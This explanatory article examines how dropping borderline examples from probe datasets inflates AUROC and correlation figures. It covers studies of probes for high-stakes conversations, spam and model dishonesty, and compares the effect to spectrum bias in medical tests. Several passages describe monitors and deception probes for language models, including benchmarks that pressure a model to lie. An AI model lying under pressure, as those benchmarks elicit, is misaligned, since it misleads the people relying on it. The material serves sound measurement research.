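# How Dropping Ambiguous Examples Inflates Claims About Probes and Features in Language Models

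## Probes, features, steering and the examples they are tested on

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots, researchers ask questions such as whether a model's internal numbers differ between true and false statements, or between harmless and harmful requests. They usually gather texts that clearly have a property and texts that clearly lack it, run both sets through the model, and look for a pattern that separates them. They often leave out texts that fit neither set, so their results are based only on the clear cases.

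### Reading and changing a model's activations

A language model processes text in layers. At every layer and word position, it computes a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, called the activation. Each layer updates the vector it receives, and the model chooses its next word from the final result. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on fitting chatbots to an organisation's values, explains that editing the vector partway through therefore changes what the model does.

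A company that runs a chatbot may want to know when a conversation is high-stakes, meaning that the chatbot's output could have serious consequences in the real world. A conversation about a drug dose qualifies, unlike one about naming a kitten. A second language model could judge every exchange, but that would take a lot of compute. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) instead trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the chatbot's activations and returns a score. This takes less compute because the chatbot has to produce the activations anyway.

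The simplest probe is linear:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. A conversation has an activation at each word position, and the probe has to combine them into one score, for instance by averaging. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system raises an alarm. Training adjusts w and b so that conversations labelled high-stakes score high and those labelled low-stakes score low. Probes are already in commercial use. Google DeepMind runs them on its Gemini model to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind them.

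An even simpler way to get the weights is to subtract the average activation of the low-stakes examples from the average activation of the high-stakes examples. This gives the difference-of-means direction. If activations had only two numbers, with a high-stakes average of (4, 1) and a low-stakes average of (1, 2), the direction would be (3, −1). A new conversation with activation (3, 1) would get 3×3 − 1×1 = 8 before b is added, and the midpoint between the two averages would get 6. Setting b to −6 puts the boundary at that midpoint, so the new conversation scores 2 and lands on the high-stakes side. Researchers use such a direction both as a probe's weights and as a hypothesis about how the model represents the property.

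A probe needs a property that somebody has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder does without one. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large stock of units, called latents, of which only a few switch on for any one input. Each latent has a direction d and, on a given input, a strength a, so that

h ≈ c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

where c is a constant and most of the strengths are zero. Researchers then interpret a latent by looking up the inputs that activate it most strongly, or by intervening with its direction, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) sets out. Someone might find a latent that switches on for talk of overdoses and bankruptcies and propose it as a "high-stakes feature". Not all latents are so selective. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines some that are active more than a tenth of the time.

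Steering means adding a direction to the activation, or removing it, while the model runs:

new h = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α sets the strength. With α at 0.5, the toy activation (3, 1) becomes (4.5, 0.5), which is further towards the high-stakes side. If the chatbot then starts to urge caution and recommend a doctor, that is some evidence that the direction influences its behaviour. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, tried this with a direction for ambiguity, asking a model when the current Dalai Lama was born. Without steering, the model wrote that the birth year involved no ambiguity, but when they added the direction it wrote that the phrasing could be slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title.

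Researchers build probes and difference-of-means directions from a contrast dataset, a collection of examples sorted into two opposed classes. They often use such a dataset to choose among latents as well. Either a person or a language model can sort the examples, and the model does so by giving each one a judge score, say from 1 to 10.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose the company tests its probe on ten conversations. The five high-stakes ones (the positives) score 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3. The five low-stakes ones (the negatives) score 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0.

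The most common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half. Five positives and five negatives make 25 pairs. The positives at 9, 8 and 7 score above all five negatives, which gives 15 pairs. The positive at 5 scores above four negatives and the one at 3 scores above three, which brings the total to 22 of 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.88. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

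AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but an alarm needs one. The true positive rate is the share of positives that the detector flags at a given threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives it flags. If the company tolerates no false positives, the threshold cannot go below 6, and the probe catches three of the five positives, a true positive rate of 0.6. If the company accepts false alarms on one negative in five, the threshold can drop to 4 and the probe catches four. Real studies set a stricter limit on the false positive rate, often 1% or 5%. Measuring a rate of 1% requires at least a hundred negatives.

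A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many positives at a strict threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor for language-model agents reached an AUROC of 0.957 on one dataset but caught only 64% of the positives at a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% at a 1% false positive rate, although AUROC averaged above 0.91. AUROC counts every pair of a positive and a negative example, and most pairs are easy to rank. A strict threshold depends on the few negatives with the highest scores, so results at that threshold depend heavily on whether the test set includes them.

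### Four kinds of middle case

Middle cases are examples that a study's labelling rule puts in neither class. The exclusion rule is the criterion, stated or implicit, for removing them from the dataset. What a good detector should do with a middle case depends on why it is in the middle, and the reasons vary.

**Intermediate degree.** Stakes come in degrees. A user deciding whether to sign a two-year phone contract could lose some money, but a bad answer would not do serious harm, so a judge might rate the stakes 5 out of 10. The case is clear. Every rater could agree on the 5, and a good probe would return a middling score.

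If one rater scores a conversation 2 and another scores it 8, the average is 5, the same as if both had chosen 5. A dataset that stores only averages therefore doesn't distinguish contested conversations from moderate ones. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) gives the example of a request that one annotator finds polite and another finds neutral, and treats the difference as a fact about how people judge, which a single majority label erases. The same problem arises in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers who evaluate models on MNLI, a large dataset for the task, "customarily" discard items that have no agreed label, according to *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022). When *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language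 Inference* (2020) compared models with many human judgements per item, the models did well where people agreed, but on the most disputed items they barely beat chance or fell below it. Part of that failure comes from the scoring, since no model can reliably guess which answer a bare majority preferred.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) uses the statement "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which is about an invented city. One could call the statement false, because there is no such city, or neither true nor false, and looking up the facts can't settle which. The paper classes a statement as "neither" if the model has too little support both for it and for its denial, so the label depends on what the model knows. The class can therefore include statements about real cities. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but it would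 fall into the same class as the Staakess statement for a model that had never encountered Bissau in training.

**Mixed behaviour.** Sometimes the label describes the model rather than the text. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that indicate whether a model recognises a name. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded names with exactly one right answer. Which names fall into this group depends on the model, so a name discarded for a small model may count as known for a larger one.

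Nikas and colleagues make a related distinction between uncertainty in the input and gaps in a model's knowledge. "Where is the bank?" may refer to a financial bank or a riverbank, and it is ambiguous for every model. Gaps in knowledge differ between models, so researchers have to identify them separately for each one.

### Ambiguous examples and hard ones

An ambiguous example has no clear correct label, while a hard example has a clear label but resembles the other class. McKenzie and colleagues tried their probe on a hard example, a message from someone who had gone to fetch a food delivery through the emergency exit doors and asked whether this was extremely wrong. The stakes are plainly low, so the probe made an error when it flagged the message. It no longer did so when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". A probe that gives the ambiguous phone contract a middling score has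 not made an error, but a study that forces the contract into one of two classes will record a mistake or a success depending on which label it assigned.

Studies meant to be demanding usually add hard examples, but a test set can be full of hard examples and still contain no ambiguous ones. Kramár and colleagues include what they call "hard negatives", harmless questions about computer security that look like attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax worked. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, went further and paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic. Probes for five models had separated broad collections of harmful and harmless requests with an AUROC between 0.996 and 0.999, but on the main set of 70 matched pairs the AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. An automated audit found that disagreement over the labels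 made little difference to the results, so doubt about the right answer does not explain the fall.

### Why researchers leave the middle out

Researchers drop ambiguous examples mainly to get cleaner labels. If a test example's label is doubtful and the probe's output doesn't match it, either could be wrong, and nobody can tell which. *AmbiSteer* (2026), a steering study of models that answer questions about images, dropped uncertain examples even though ambiguity was the property under study. An annotator sorted 1,928 questions into ambiguous, non-ambiguous, uncertain and poor quality, and the study kept the 1,628 labelled ambiguous or non-ambiguous. Removing the 186 poor-quality questions is routine. But the 114 uncertain ones are questions that the annotator could not confidently classify as ambiguous or non-ambiguous, and a system in use would have to answer such questions too.

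The other reason for dropping ambiguous examples is statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. Psychologists have long used the extreme-groups design, which keeps only the high and low ends of a graded variable. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) describes how Alfred Binet did this in 1900, when he compared the five most intelligent children in a class of 32 with the six least intelligent. For a given number of participants, using the extremes gives more power, which helps when a simple screening test can select people for a more demanding measurement. But *Extreme Groups Designs* (Preacher, 2015) points out that if the researcher already has the full data, deleting the middle lowers power because it shrinks the sample. Research on probes seems closer to this second case. Once a judge has scored a conversation, running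 it through the model takes little compute, so the argument from power is weak and the case for dropping ambiguous examples has to rest mostly on clean labels.

Preacher also warns against generalising standardised effect sizes from extreme groups to the whole population, and the same caution applies to AUROC. A figure of 0.95 on clear cases may be correct for those cases but not for the study's target population, which is the full set of inputs that its claim is about. That population may be every conversation the chatbot has, including those about phone contracts.

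Other faults in a dataset can distort the same figures even when it includes every middle case. Class imbalance means that one class is much more common than the other. If one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, a false positive rate of 1% produces about ten false alarms for every real case. A topic confound arises when the two classes also differ in subject, length or wording, so a direction fitted to them may encode that difference instead. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) describes this risk for steering. A change of dataset means that the probe is tested on inputs unlike those it was trained on. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a simple linear probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in very long ones.

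## How borderline examples are removed from the datasets

Researchers can remove borderline cases, such as a two-year phone contract, from the training data, the test data or both. If they remove them from the training data, the probe learns its boundary from clear cases alone. If they remove them from the test data, the AUROC and false positive rate measure performance only on clear cases. If they apply the same exclusion rule to both, the test doesn't measure how the probe handles the kind of cases left out of training.

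### Cutting on a judge's score and confidence

McKenzie and colleagues applied one such rule throughout their study of high-stakes conversations. To build the training set, they asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, involving the same kinds of people. In one high-stakes situation, a teacher and her students find that a chemical plant is dumping untreated waste into the sea. In its low-stakes counterpart, another teacher's class loses interest in a compost project. GPT-4o then turned each situation into messages that someone might send, varying their tone, length and language. Finally, it gave each message two ratings from 1 to 10, one for the stakes and one for its confidence in the stakes rating.

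The researchers removed every message with a stakes score from 4 to 7 and every message that GPT-4o had rated with low confidence. They labeled the remaining messages low-stakes if they scored 1 to 3 and high-stakes if they scored 8 to 10.

The two cuts remove different examples. The score cut removes the phone contract because the judge rated it 5, even if the judge is confident in that rating. A message that reads only "Should I take it?" could be about a pill or a parking space. A judge might guess 8 with a confidence of 3, and then only the confidence cut removes it. Neither cut measures disagreement between people, because a single model supplies both the score and the confidence, and it can be confident in a rating that others would dispute.

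One of the removed messages is an argument for disclosing an error, on the grounds that "honesty must prevail" and that disclosure would protect "our integrity". The error could be in a drug trial or a school newsletter, so a reader can't tell how high the stakes are. Another message describes journalists checking claims about the economic benefits of an organic farming project, where the stakes seem moderate. GPT-4o had been told to make each message either high-stakes or low-stakes, but some still fell in between. Asking for opposites doesn't guarantee a dataset without middle cases, and nobody would have noticed these without the rating step.

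Another filter removed examples that were too easy. The researchers trained a classifier that uses only which words a message contains, then dropped messages with the words that most strongly indicated high stakes, such as "crisis" and "emergency", or low stakes, such as "minor" and "delightful". This filter makes the task harder, and the training set of about 8,000 messages lacks some of the most obvious examples as well as the ambiguous ones.

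For testing, McKenzie and colleagues used six existing collections, including doctors' reports, social media posts about mental health and requests that try to provoke harmful output. They drew roughly 1,000 to 4,000 items from each collection, had GPT-4o rate them with the same prompt, discarded the ambiguous ones and balanced the two classes. They also removed ambiguous items from the development sets, from which they took extra training examples. In a summary post, they report that adding 256 of these examples raised the average AUROC above 0.97. They describe the word filter in that post but don't mention removing ambiguous items.

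The paper gives two different minimum confidence scores for keeping an example. Three passages give 8, and one of them applies it to both training and test data. The step-by-step account of the test sets gives 6. If 6 is right, the test sets include examples with a confidence of 6 or 7, which the training set excludes, so they are somewhat less clean than the training data.

The paper also doesn't give the number of examples dropped, which can only be roughly guessed from the final sizes. The mental health test set has 540 posts, so 46% were removed if the researchers drew 1,000, and more than 86% if they drew 4,000. The largest test set, of conversations from Anthropic, has 2,984 items, so even a draw of 4,000 would have lost only about a quarter. Balancing accounts for an unknown part of these losses, since it discards clear cases from whichever class is larger. The researchers released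 their code and the filtered datasets, and the original collections are public, so someone could rerun the ratings and count the dropped examples.

### How the high-stakes probe scored, and how people rated the same items

The probe reached an average AUROC of 0.916 on the six test collections and above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages. Both test sets were filtered to remove borderline examples, so their absence can't explain the gap. The gap is more likely due to the change of dataset, because real medical reports and chat logs are not much like GPT-4o's short messages.

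The probe's detection rate is 43% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. The false positive rate was measured on conversations that GPT-4o had scored from 1 to 3. A company would presumably not want an alarm for most conversations about phone contracts either, but the test sets contain no such conversations, so the study couldn't measure how often they would trigger one.

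Members of the team then rated about 20 items from each test collection on the same scale, with two people rating each item. The two raters differed by 1.69 points on average. When the researchers split the scores at 5 to get two classes, the raters agreed on 77.6% of the items. Agreement was lowest on Aya Redteaming, a set of multilingual prompts written to elicit harmful output, at 58% with a margin of error of 21 points. Two people choosing between the classes by coin flip would agree half the time. Many of the Aya Redteaming prompts depend on cultural knowledge. The paper's example asks for a funny story about sati, the historical Hindu practice of widow-burning.

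These items had already passed GPT-4o's filter, which removed the items GPT-4o scored as ambiguous but left in many that people dispute. Some of the disagreement comes from the split at 5, which forces a rater's moderate scores into one class or the other. But the moderate scores also show that a person placed in the middle an item that GPT-4o had placed at one end. People and GPT-4o differed by 1.57 points on average. If GPT-4o scores an item 8 and a rater scores it 6, the item stays in the dataset, but filtering on the rater's score would have removed it, so a different judge would have produced a different set of ambiguous items.

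McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may have learned GPT-4o's own criteria for high stakes, but note that people's labels matched GPT-4o's on 86.7% of the items, more often than they matched each other's. This agreement supports the labels on the items that remained, but doesn't show whether people would have dropped the same items as GPT-4o.

### A cascade for uncertain cases, tested without them

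The missing cases matter most for the study's cascade, in which the probe scores every conversation and a language model checks only the least certain cases. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to the language model, then averaged the two scores. With one language model, checking 40% of the conversations this way worked as well as having the model judge all of them alone, and it cut the model's compute by more than half.

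The test sets contain conversations about which the probe was uncertain, but none that GPT-4o had rated as moderate, so the language model always had a clear label to recover. Suppose the language model can check 200 conversations out of 1,000. In the published test, all 200 are clear cases on which the probe was uncertain, and a stronger model can often correct such errors. Now suppose that 300 of the 1,000 are moderate cases like the phone contract. A good probe gives them middling scores, so they may take up most of the 200 places. The language model would then mostly be confirming that moderate cases are moderate, while some of the probe's real errors would go unchecked.

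The cascade might still be worthwhile under those conditions, but the experiment doesn't test that. The authors warn that a system in use would look very different. They would not recommend that such a system send on the conversations around the median, since conversations are flagged as high-stakes so that something else can examine them.

### Requiring raters to agree

Studies with several human raters can keep only the examples on which the raters agree. *DisaBench* (2026) is a benchmark for harms to disabled people in language models' responses rather than a probe study, but it kept the disputed examples, so its figures show how many examples this rule would remove. Two raters judged each pair of prompt and response as harmful or safe. They agreed on 382 pairs and disagreed on 143, which a fifth rater decided.

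Among the agreed pairs, 17.5% were harmful, or about 67. The fifth rater classed 57 of the 143 disputed pairs as harmful, so including them raises the total to about 124 and the share to 23.6%. A rule that required agreement would therefore have removed 46% of the harmful pairs from a detector's test set, but only 21% of the safe ones. A different fifth rater might have divided the disputed pairs differently.

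The strictness of the agreement rule also makes a large difference. For *MetaHarm* (2025), domain experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo each labelled 19,422 YouTube videos as harmful or harmless. At least two of the three agreed on about 93% of the videos, but all three agreed on only 29%. Requiring unanimity would therefore remove most of the dataset. It would also raise the share of harmful videos from 78% under majority agreement to 90%, because the three rarely all agreed that a video was harmless.

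### Requiring the model to behave consistently

Labels that describe the model need another kind of rule, because researchers have to observe what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, discarded names about which a model got exactly one fact right. *HACK* (2025), a study of why models give false answers, took the model's most likely answer to each question and sampled five more with some randomness. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, models got about 66% of the questions right every time and about 30% wrong every time. They got less than 6% right only some of the time, and the rest of the study left these out.

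That is a small loss, but six attempts are a coarse way to find mixed cases. Suppose the model's most likely answer is correct and each sampled answer has a 90% chance of being correct. All five samples are then correct with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so more than half of such questions would count as fully known despite the 10% error rate. The researchers also sampled with fairly low randomness, which makes repeated answers more alike. Some mixed cases therefore remain in the dataset, labeled as clear ones.

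*Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) trains models to decline questions they can't answer. It uses a strict threshold to sort questions into known and unknown, and the stated aim is to reduce ambiguous cases near the boundary. The researchers validated the labels by checking that accuracy was high on the known questions and very low on the unknown ones. Any strict rule of this type would probably pass that check, because it selects questions by whether the model answers them correctly.

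A stricter condition is that the model must also be right. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty, and kept only examples on which the model's own belief was correct. For spam, they showed the model an email, asked whether it was spam and compared the strength of "Yes" with that of "No":

difference = score of "Yes" − score of "No"

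A spam email stayed in the dataset if the difference was above zero, and a legitimate email stayed in if the difference was below zero. The dishonesty examples came from MASK, a benchmark in which a model is first asked a neutral question and then pressured to lie. A question stayed in only if the model had answered the neutral version correctly.

They justify the filtering by saying that a probe should detect a property such as dishonesty, not the model's factual accuracy. This makes sense for MASK, since a model with a mistaken belief can state a falsehood without lying. It is less convincing for spam, because whether an email is spam doesn't depend on the model. In the filtered spam data, every spam email has a positive difference and every legitimate email has a negative one. The model's own answer would therefore separate the two classes with an AUROC of exactly 1, regardless of how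 the model did on the emails that the filter removed. A probe's score on this test shows how well it recovers the answer the model already gives, but a spam filter in use would also have to classify emails that the model gets wrong.

The rule also makes the dataset depend on the model. Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated the spam experiment on Qwen models of different sizes and found that probes on larger models often needed fewer spam examples. If they filtered the emails separately for each model, as the rule implies, the models were tested on slightly different emails, which could explain part of the trend.

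Tyagi and Heimersheim's rule still keeps many middle cases. A spam email with a difference of 0.01 stays in, although the model is almost undecided about it. They call the threshold permissive for this reason and plan to require a larger difference in either direction. That would give them cleaner examples of what the model believes. If they applied the stricter threshold to the test set too, it would also remove the emails on which a probe is most likely to fail.

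Removing examples based on the model's behaviour can also remove a confound. *Inside-Out* (2025) studies facts that a model knows internally but doesn't state. The researchers trained a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, using only questions for which the model's most likely answer was correct. They paired that answer with a wrong one that the model had also generated for the same question. If all questions were included, most correct answers would come from questions the model knows and most wrong answers from questions it doesn't. The probe could then learn to recognise familiar questions without learning anything about the answers. Because the rule applies to training, the researchers can still test the probe on a wider range of questions.

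### Building the two classes from distant sources

Some datasets have no borderline examples to remove because nobody wrote any. For example, researchers often study harmfulness by contrasting the blatantly harmful requests in AdvBench with the everyday instructions in Alpaca, and neither source is likely to contain borderline requests.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used a more controlled version for deception. The dataset presented about 200 factual statements, such as one about the size of blue whales, as the model's own words. Each statement appeared twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. Because the statements are identical in both classes, differences in topic and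 wording can't confound the results. But the dataset has no examples in which the model is told to be somewhat tactful, or to mention a problem only if someone asks.

The choice of instructions mattered more than anything else in the design. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings, and the pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of factual statements. With the default pair, the probe scored an AUROC of 0.374 on one set of MASK questions, which is worse than chance. A pair about giving a convenient answer instead of a true one raised this to 0.697. Probes trained on examples from the test collections reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections.

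Those last figures show that a linear probe can separate honest and deceptive responses in nearly all of these collections. The default probe therefore fails because its two training classes don't match the test. This failure isn't direct evidence about borderline lies, because the test also included new situations and new motives for lying.

Researchers can also narrow the definition until fewer cases are borderline. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) target statements that the model believes to be false, which excludes misleading statements that are true. Their training set of 163,016 transcripts uses a narrower definition, limited to falsehoods that contradict something established earlier in the conversation, which can be labeled from the text alone. They estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong after extensive filtering by language models. The language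 model that made this estimate used a similar definition, so the figure measures how consistently the labels follow the definition. It doesn't cover misleading truths, which a reader with a broader idea of deception would also want to know about.

### How much the rules remove

Few of these rules are reported with a count of the examples they remove. Gulati and Wunder (2026) give one in *Auditing the Judge*, where probes predict whether a model's answer to a maths problem is correct. They removed answers that hit the length limit, ended in an error or had no usable reference answer. This excluded 1,682 of 63,876 records (2.6%), and they state that their results describe only the remaining answers. Most of the excluded records are not ambiguous in the way the phone contract example is, because a maths answer is either right or wrong, although it can't be checked if it is unfinished.

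Even so, the share of answers removed differs widely between models. The test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, has 5,000 problems. The published sample sizes imply that Qwen2.5 7B lost 51 of its answers there, about 1%, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 534, almost 11%. Llama also had the highest error rate on the answers that remained. Its AUROC for MATH excludes the 534 removed answers, which a user would still have received, cut off or broken.

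| Study | Property | Rule for leaving examples out | Stage | Share removed | Share reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | High stakes | Judge score of 4–7, or low confidence | Training and test | Unknown | No |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | Spam, dishonesty | Model's own belief is wrong | Training and test | Unknown | No |
| *HACK* | Knowledge of a fact | Some of six answers right, some wrong | Before all later experiments | Under 6% | Yes |
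| Gulati and Wunder | Correct maths answer | Answer cut off, failed or impossible to check | Training and test | 2.6% overall, almost 11% in one test set | Yes |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Deception | None needed, as the instructions are opposites | Training | None | Not applicable |

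## How removal raises the measured separation

Dropping middle cases raises a probe's AUROC even if the probe doesn't change. A positive and a negative are hardest to rank when both lie close to the boundary, so without those cases the average pair is easier to rank.

### One probe on three test sets

In a simple model, each conversation has a stakes value t, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. A conversation is high-stakes if t is above 0 and low-stakes if t is below 0. The phone contract might have t = 0.2, which makes it only just high-stakes. The probe gives each conversation a score s. The model assumes that s and t are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and the average score rises in a straight line with the stakes. Their correlation ρ is 0 if the score carries no information about the stakes and 1 if it tracks them perfectly.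 The example below uses a probe with ρ = 0.6, which is useful but far from perfect.

The middle cases are the third of conversations nearest the boundary, with t between −0.43 and 0.43, and the rest are clear cases. In four of every nine pairs of a positive and a negative conversation, both are clear cases, and the probe ranks 86% of these pairs correctly. Another four in nine pair a clear case with a middle case, and the probe ranks 75% of them correctly. In the remaining one in nine, both are middle cases, and the probe ranks 59% correctly, not much better than chance. The weighted average is an AUROC of 0.78. A study that drops the middle third discards five of every nine pairs and reports an AUROC of 0.86, because the pairs that remain are the easiest to rank.

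The figure for the full set has an exact formula. Draw a positive with stakes t₁ and score s₁, and a negative with stakes t₂ and score s₂. A random pair of conversations has t₁ above 0 and t₂ below 0 one time in four, so

AUROC = 4 × P(s₁ − s₂ > 0, t₁ > 0, −t₂ > 0)

The three quantities in the brackets are jointly normal. The difference s₁ − s₂ has a correlation of ρ/√2 with each of the other two, because subtracting an unrelated second score makes the spread √2 times as large. The other two are uncorrelated. A standard result gives the probability that three such quantities are all positive: 1/8 plus the sum of the arcsines of their three correlations, divided by 4π. Two of the arcsines are equal and the third is zero, which leads to

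AUROC = 1/2 + (2/π)·arcsin(ρ/√2)

This is 0.78 when ρ = 0.6. It is 0.5 when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1, as expected.

There is no such tidy formula once the middle cases are gone, but the reason for the rise is easy to see. Write the score as a part that follows the stakes plus random error e, which has a standard deviation of 1:

s = ρt + √(1 − ρ²)·e

If the positive lies a distance a above the boundary and the negative a distance b below it, the probe ranks them correctly with probability

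Φ(ρ(a + b)/√(2(1 − ρ²)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Removing middle cases changes neither ρ nor the error. It only makes a and b larger. The average distance from the boundary is 0.80 in the full set, 1.09 without the middle third, and 1.53 if the study keeps only cases more than one standard deviation from the boundary. Averaging the probability over all the pairs that remain, by numerical integration, gives these AUROCs:

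| Correlation ρ | All cases | Middle third removed | Only cases beyond one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In the last column, 32% of the cases remain. On those cases, the probe with ρ = 0.6 has an AUROC of 0.94, the same as a much better probe, with ρ = 0.9, has on the full set. Someone who compared two papers by their headline figures would call the two probes equally good.

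A useless probe (top row) stays at chance however many cases a study removes. An AUROC well above 0.5 on clear cases is therefore still evidence that the activations carry some information about the property, though it is much weaker evidence of how much information they carry.

### The same effect in correlations

Psychologists usually report correlations rather than AUROCs, and for these the effect has an exact formula. Let u be the standard deviation of t after the removal divided by the standard deviation before it. Dropping the middle spreads out the remaining cases, so u is above 1. On the line that relates score to stakes, the slope is still ρ and the variance of the error is still 1 − ρ². The variance of the scores is therefore now ρ²u² + 1 − ρ², and the new correlation is

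r′ = ρu/√(1 + ρ²(u² − 1))

Removing the middle third of cases raises u, the ratio of the standard deviation after removal to the standard deviation before, to 1.21, and a correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.67. Keeping only the cases more than one standard deviation from the mean raises u to 1.59 and the correlation to 0.77.

Preacher and colleagues measured this inflation in simulations of 1,000 cases each, with correlations from 0 to 1. They compared the full data with the outer two thirds and with the outer half. The inflation was small for correlations near 0 or 1 and large in between, and they put the peak near 0.5. *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources* recommends selecting extreme participants for expensive brain scans. It acknowledges that this selection inflates correlations, but notes that a true correlation of zero stays at zero.

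Dropping the ambiguous examples doesn't change the slope if the relationship is a straight line. If each additional point of stakes raises the probe's score by 0.2 on average in the full set, it also does so in the clear cases alone. Preacher and colleagues therefore advise researchers who use extreme groups to report raw slopes. A probe study could do this by reporting how much the score rises per point on the judge's scale.

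A reader can also undo the inflation. The statistician Karl Pearson published a formula in 1903 for correlations from a restricted range of cases. Preacher and colleagues point out that it also works for extreme groups, though they had not seen any recent study of extreme groups apply it. In the notation above, swapping ρ and r′ and replacing u with 1/u turns 0.77 back into 0.6. Calculating u requires the spread of the judge scores before filtering. Studies that don't publish even the number of examples they dropped rarely give enough information for this.

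### Where the model could be wrong

Real data may depart from the model in ways that make the effect larger or smaller, for example in the shape of the distribution. If conversations fall into two well-separated groups, there are few middle cases to remove, so removal has little effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, simulated medical tests for a disease defined by a threshold on a continuous trait, as diabetes is defined by blood sugar. In both simulations, 20% of people had the disease. When the trait followed a single bell curve, the test correctly identified 85% of people with the disease and 95% of people without it. When the trait had two peaks, with fewer people near the threshold, the figures were 98% and 99%.

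Two humps in the data can reflect a real division in the population, or a researcher can create them by choosing the sick from a hospital and the healthy from the street. If the researcher created them, the high figures are accurate only for the study, not for the population. A contrast dataset has two humps by construction, so finding out whether the division is real requires looking at the unfiltered conversations.

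The correction from Pearson's formula also assumes that the probe's score rises in a straight line as topics become more dangerous. Suppose a probe responds only to very dangerous topics, so that its score is flat from trivial conversations up to moderate ones and then rises sharply. On clear cases it looks just like a probe whose score rises steadily. Only the middle cases would reveal the difference, so without them the correction would be wrong and the remaining data wouldn't show it. Preacher and colleagues quote the psychologist Quinn McNemar, who told a conference in 1960 that with extreme groups "everybody is kept in a state of blissful ignorance".

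The model also assumes that the filter depends only on the stakes, not on the probe's errors. Some filters break this assumption. One of the stronger filters that Tyagi and Heimersheim plan to explore uses a probe to decide what the language model really believes. If the filtering probe and the tested probe read similar activations, they will tend to make mistakes on the same examples. Dropping the examples on which the filter disagrees with the label would then also remove many of the tested probe's errors, and the AUROC could rise by far more than it does in the table.

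### Medical tests on the very sick and the very healthy

Medical researchers have measured this effect directly and call it spectrum bias, or the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith and colleagues trace the idea to a 1978 paper by David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein, who argued that studies of new tests often include too narrow a range of patients. They illustrate it with a pregnancy test tested at an antenatal clinic. Almost everyone there is either well into a pregnancy or a friend or relative who is not pregnant, so the test looks better than it would in the wider community, where some women are only days pregnant. Hall, Kea and Wang (2019), in *Recognising Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests Part 1*, say such samples contain too many of the "sickest of the sick" and the "wellest of the well". They list dropping indeterminate results as a common cause, which is close to what a judge-score filter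 does.

A study of Covid antibody tests comes closest to a controlled experiment. In *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) used blood samples from 856 people in a German population study and weighted the results to represent all 4,185 participants. As a reference, they measured how strongly each sample blocked a harmless virus carrying the coronavirus's spike protein, and counted a value of 20 or more as positive. They scored the tests on all the samples, then again on the 615 that remained after they removed the 241 with values between 1 and 100. They fixed the cut-offs in advance and ran the comparison only once, so they did not try several cut-offs and pick the most dramatic result.

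The table gives each test's sensitivity, the medical name for the true positive rate.

| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, middle removed |
|---|---|---|
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% |
| In-house test (IgG antibodies) | 89.2% | 98.2% |
| Roche N | 93.9% | 100% |
| Roche S | 97.2% | 99.5% |

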